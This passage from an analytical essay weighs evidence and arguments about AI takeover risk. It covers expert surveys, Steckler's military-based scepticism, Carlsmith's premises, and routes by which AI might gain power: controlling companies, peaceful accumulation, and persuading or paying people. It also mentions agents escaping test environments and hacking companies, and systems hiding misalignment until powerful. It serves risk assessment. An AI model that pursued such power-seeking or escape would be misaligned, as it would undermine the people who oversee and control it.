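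If he is right, the high estimates in the field partly reflect knowledge, and outsiders would raise theirs if they learned more. But the same pattern would appear if people in the field were good at persuading others, whether or not their arguments were sound. Someone can learn the arguments for expecting takeover from their best advocates without hearing the best objections. Self-selection could also produce the pattern, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety and sceptics may never do so.

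Field's data can't distinguish between these explanations. The correlations are weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and doubting that catastrophic risks are overstated is 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They know the vocabulary because of their job and probably took the job because they were worried, so they could produce some of the correlation on their own. Repeating the analysis without them would show whether the correlation remains. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

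Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions changed little, and the differences between the texts' effects weren't statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that a good argument quickly persuades people. But only about 28 people started each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes of reading can't show how several years in the field would change people's opinions.

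The 2023 collaboration is a better test of whether ignorance explains scepticism. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well, but their final estimate was 0.12%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain their low estimates, though it may well explain why many other machine learning researchers aren't worried.

Groups already differed in their estimates in the early 2010s, when the field was very small. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from that period that asked how good or bad the effects of human-level AI would be if people eventually built it. Two groups with a theoretical interest in the subject gave existential catastrophe a probability of 18% and 24%, and two more technical groups gave it 6% and 8%. The organisations, courses and jobs that later grew up around AI safety can't have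 caused this difference. It could have come from self-selection, since people who find the future of AI alarming may prefer to study it theoretically, or from the theorists having thought about the question longer.

Asking the same people repeatedly would help separate self-selection from the other two explanations, because recruitment can't explain why the same people's answers change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the institute repeated a summer 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040.

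A panel alone can't show whether people learned something true or were merely persuaded. To help distinguish the two, researchers could randomly assign some members to study the best arguments for expecting takeover and others the best arguments against it, then have everyone study the other side's. If most people ended up near the same estimate regardless of which side they studied first, the balance of arguments would probably explain it. Persuasion would be a better explanation if their estimates still favored the side they studied first.

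### Steckler's case against takeover

A sceptic can leave all this aside and argue about whether AI systems could seize power. Steckler (2026) does so in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, drawing on his experience as a company commander in the US military. He thinks a takeover by force would require AI systems that are motivated to attempt it and able to defeat or deter armies, and humans careless enough to let them. The AI systems could take over armies' existing weapons, build their own, or get political and military leaders to order their forces to stand down.

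Steckler expects the US military to be far slower to hand control to AI than takeover scenarios assume. Its equipment is spread across about 750 overseas bases, and most of it is physically secured, operated by people and not connected to the internet. He was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons, and says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. Military drones still need people to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

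Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the system that controls US nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He thinks replacing enough equipment to make a takeover possible would take a long time, during which people would become more alert to the danger. No single obstacle is insurmountable, but he thinks AI is unlikely to overcome all of them.

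These claims mostly concern Carlsmith's premise 5, the step from serious damage to permanent disempowerment. If Steckler persuaded a reader to lower that premise's probability from 40% to 10%, Carlsmith's original estimate would fall from about 5% to 1.3%.

Doubts about whether AI could defeat an army, including Steckler's, also apply to AI-enabled coups, though perhaps less, since a head of government could order the army to buy AI-controlled weapons. Steckler's argument could therefore lower the estimated probability of both AI takeover and AI-enabled coups, but increase the share of the combined risk that comes from power concentration.

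Steckler also recommends that safety advocates shift their emphasis to nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in military systems. He argues that officials will take these dangers more seriously and that many of the same solutions would reduce takeover risk. Someone who puts the probability of takeover at 30% could agree with this advice for purely practical reasons.

People who think takeover is likely have several answers to such arguments. Cotra, whom Steckler quotes, thinks AI companies may hand so much work to AI agents that the agents come to control the companies and the development of later systems, and that armies may depend on AI by then. An army that takes twenty years to change could therefore only delay a takeover, unless people used the time to solve alignment. Armies may also change faster under pressure, as the American cavalry's switch from horses to tanks during a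 world war suggests.

Carlsmith adds that AI systems might gain most of their power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services, and might pay or persuade people to do physical work for them. Steckler's points about drones and military bases have little bearing on this route, which doesn't involve defeating an army. Soares doubts that humans would get many chances to learn from their mistakes. As Lifland quotes him, he thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone.

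The number of routes matters too. Suppose each of Steckler's three routes needs four unlikely events, and each event has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Each route then has about a 6% chance of succeeding, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. An obstacle that blocks all the routes, such as AI systems never wanting power, would lower the total much more than one that blocks only the theft of drones.

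### Evidence the founders didn't have

Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no AI systems of the relevant kind to observe when they wrote their early work, so they had to reason about what such systems would do. By late 2026, people could also look at what AI agents had done. Steckler is sceptical about takeover but says that agents escaping from isolated test environments, hacking companies and probing government websites "warrant serious concern".

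Such events bear mainly on premises 3 and 4, which concern whether AI systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend. Suppose a reader starts with Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 and thinks this kind of behaviour is three times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Her probability for the premise should then rise to 67%, which would raise Carlsmith's original total from about 5% to nearly 9%. The events are much weaker evidence about premise 5, because breaking into a company's computers doesn't show that an agent could defeat an army. Steckler can therefore take the incidents seriously and still think takeover unlikely.

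Explaining where the concern came from casts less doubt on this evidence than on the founders' arguments, but it still casts some, because researchers who worry about takeover design many of the tests for it and may publish mainly the alarming results. An incident that surprises the company responsible is harder to dismiss on those grounds. It also matters what the agent was trying to do, because if a user had told it to break into the company, the incident would be evidence about misuse.

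An incident can also be a reason to lower an estimate. Some people had feared that misaligned systems would behave well until they were powerful enough to win. If the systems instead cause visible trouble early, developers and governments have time to respond. The US government has already shown that it can act quickly against a particular model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

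Theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, but they expected to raise their estimates if AI systems demonstrably acquired dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. If they have since seen such evidence and still say 0.12%, they should explain why it didn't raise their estimate. The concerned group expected to become less worried if evaluators found no such abilities by 2030.

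Published figures make it hard to tell whether estimates have changed. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for a disaster of the same size. These figures show no obvious increase, but the 2026 panel had different members, and its answers assume a particular pace of progress. The question also includes disasters caused by misuse and accidents, and excludes any takeover that kills few people.

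The 2026 panel was much more worried about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The superforecasters, who were the more pessimistic group on this question, may simply have more confidence than the experts that people will contain a disaster before it becomes global. If the institute asks the same people the same questions again in a year or two, their answers will show whether new evidence about AI behaviour has changed their view of the largest disasters as well.
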